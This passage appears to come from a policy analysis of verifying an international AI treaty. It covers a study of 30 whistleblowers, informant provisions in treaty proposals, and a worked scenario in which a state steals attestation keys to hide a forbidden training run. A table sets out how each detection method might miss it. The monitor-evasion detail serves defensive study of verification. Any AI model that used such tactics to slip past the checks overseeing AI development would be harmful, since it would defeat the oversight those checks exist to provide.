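If the hardware fails, a whistleblower may still alert the verifier. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 whistleblowers to find out what makes people report wrongdoing. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Where information was missing, Beri and Baker give a minimum or a range.

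| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Knew the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| First reported it within a year of finding out | At least 67% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Had a financial motive, at least in part | 27% |
| Reported anonymously | 13% |
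| Received death threats | 13% |

Beri and Baker conclude that an AI whistleblower office should offer rewards, protection and anonymous channels. The study's evidence is strongest for protection, because fear of retaliation discouraged more than 40% of the whistleblowers. The argument for rewards relies partly on economic research, since money was rarely available in these 30 cases.

The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. It can't show what share of insiders stay silent, or how likely a hidden violation is to produce a whistleblower. It also overrepresents famous people, which probably explains why so few were anonymous.

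The biggest difficulty for a treaty is that 73% of the cases happened in the United States. An American who reports fraud may lose their career, but the scientists in Iraq's germ-weapons programme risked execution. The organisations also had a median of about 38,000 employees, and the wrongdoing typically lasted around three years. A secret training run could involve far fewer people and finish in a few months.

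### Informants under an AI treaty

Treaty proposals often rely on informants. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which five include protection for whistleblowers and four include interviews or human intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a full draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and combine chip monitoring with whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and short-notice inspections.

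*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research and puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects. It suggests anonymous channels, asylum that extends to the whistleblower's family, and rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Nobody is likely to collect a fine from a government that has cheated, so the parties could pay rewards from a common fund instead.

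He also suggests that inspectors interview researchers, possibly under the supervision of the researchers' own government. Supervision could protect the researchers from mistreatment, but few people would accuse their government with an official in the room. He further suggests that national leaders announce that secret AI projects are a serious offence even when a superior orders them. A cheating leader could make the same announcement, but it would still tell staff the rules.

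A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person had an independent 1% chance of talking, a team of six would have about a 6% chance of a leak and a group of 200 about an 87% chance. In reality people influence each other, so these figures only illustrate the difference in scale. A training run would normally need more people than the six behind TEE.fail, but Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect, and a government can copy an AI system more easily than it can recruit a loyal scientist.

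Many of the people involved might not know they were breaking the rules. A technician could install a circuit board that his manager calls test equipment, and an engineer could start a training run believing that the government had declared it. Officially, most staff at the Soviet germ-weapons institutes didn't know they were breaking the rules either. Nearly all of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers understood the wrongdoing they reported, so a government that keeps its staff ignorant removes most of its potential informants. One remedy would be to let employees read what their government has declared about their data centre and compare it with what they see.

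### A stolen key and a hidden training run

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and says the chips only run approved models for users. The state then extracts the attestation keys from some of the servers. Those servers can now train a forbidden model while sending the verifier signed statements that they are running the approved software.

Gloria Z, who wrote her analysis during a MIRI fellowship, estimates how little hardware this would take. If each chip does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, 1% of the chips would do 10¹⁷. They would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The same sum for larger shares, with electricity use at about one kilowatt per chip, gives:

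| Chips diverted | Share of the data centre | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Power used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 116 days | 0.1 megawatts |
| 500 | 5% | 23 days | 0.5 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 10% | 12 days | 1 megawatt |

These times assume that the chips run at full speed, which they rarely do. At half speed, each run would take twice as long. A much larger violation would be harder to hide, because the state would need all 10,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ in 116 days.

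Several groups would have some chance of noticing the smallest of these runs:

| Who might notice | Evidence | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checking attestations | Two machines reporting the same identity, if the state is careless | Every signature is valid |
| Verifier re-running samples of the declared work | Results that the declared program does not reproduce | The other 9,900 chips can do the declared work |
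| Verifier's network taps | Traffic that the declared work does not explain | The 100 chips may exchange data only among themselves |
| Verifier's power meters | Training uses electricity in a different pattern from serving users | The change is tiny beside the total |
| Inspectors on site | Interposers or rewired servers | The equipment may be gone once the state has the keys |
| Outside researchers | The flaw that exposed the keys | They would learn nothing about the run |
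| Intelligence services | Purchases, intercepted messages or an agent's report | A small project leaves few traces |
| Staff | Orders, computer logs or an unfamiliar model | They may think the run is legal, or be afraid to talk |
| Experts testing the state's later models | Abilities that the declared training can't explain | The state may keep the model secret |

If the state invented results for the 100 chips, about 1% of its records would be false, and a verifier that re-ran 300 samples at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A careful state would instead give that work to the other 9,900 chips, each of which would have to do about 1% more than it declared. Every sample would then reproduce correctly. To detect the missing 1%, the verifier would need a very accurate estimate of how much work the whole data centre could do, and Baker and colleagues list such estimates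 among the unsolved research problems.

The verifier could also require a chip to respond quickly to a query about the approved model, which it could do only with the model in its memory. A chip that had to fetch the answer from another server would respond late. Cankaya puts the extra delay at one or two millionths of a second, and he knows of no one who has yet used this method to tell one server's memory from another's.

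The state could shorten the run by using more chips, but this would make it more conspicuous on the meters. With 1,000 chips, the run would finish in 12 days, leaving staff and spies little time to notice, but the remaining chips would have to do 11% more work than declared. Using 100 chips would barely change the meter readings, but the state would have to keep the run secret for about four months.

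If a university found the same flaw a year later and published it, the verifier would learn that it should not have trusted the old attestations, but not which ones the state had forged. Under Cankaya's design, it could go back to the stored hashes and demand more of the original data, but the state would already have the model by then.

A state might not need to steal keys. Gloria Z notes that an attestation covers one virtual machine, while the server's owner may be able to start a second one that reports nothing. The state could also run the model on undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. They also report that hundreds of thousands of AI chips, or even millions, have no publicly known owner. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find a hidden group of 1,000 chips,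 and expect difficulty finding groups of fewer than 100. If hiding chips stays that easy, a cheating state may never use its best hardware attacks, and outsiders will be even less likely to learn about them.
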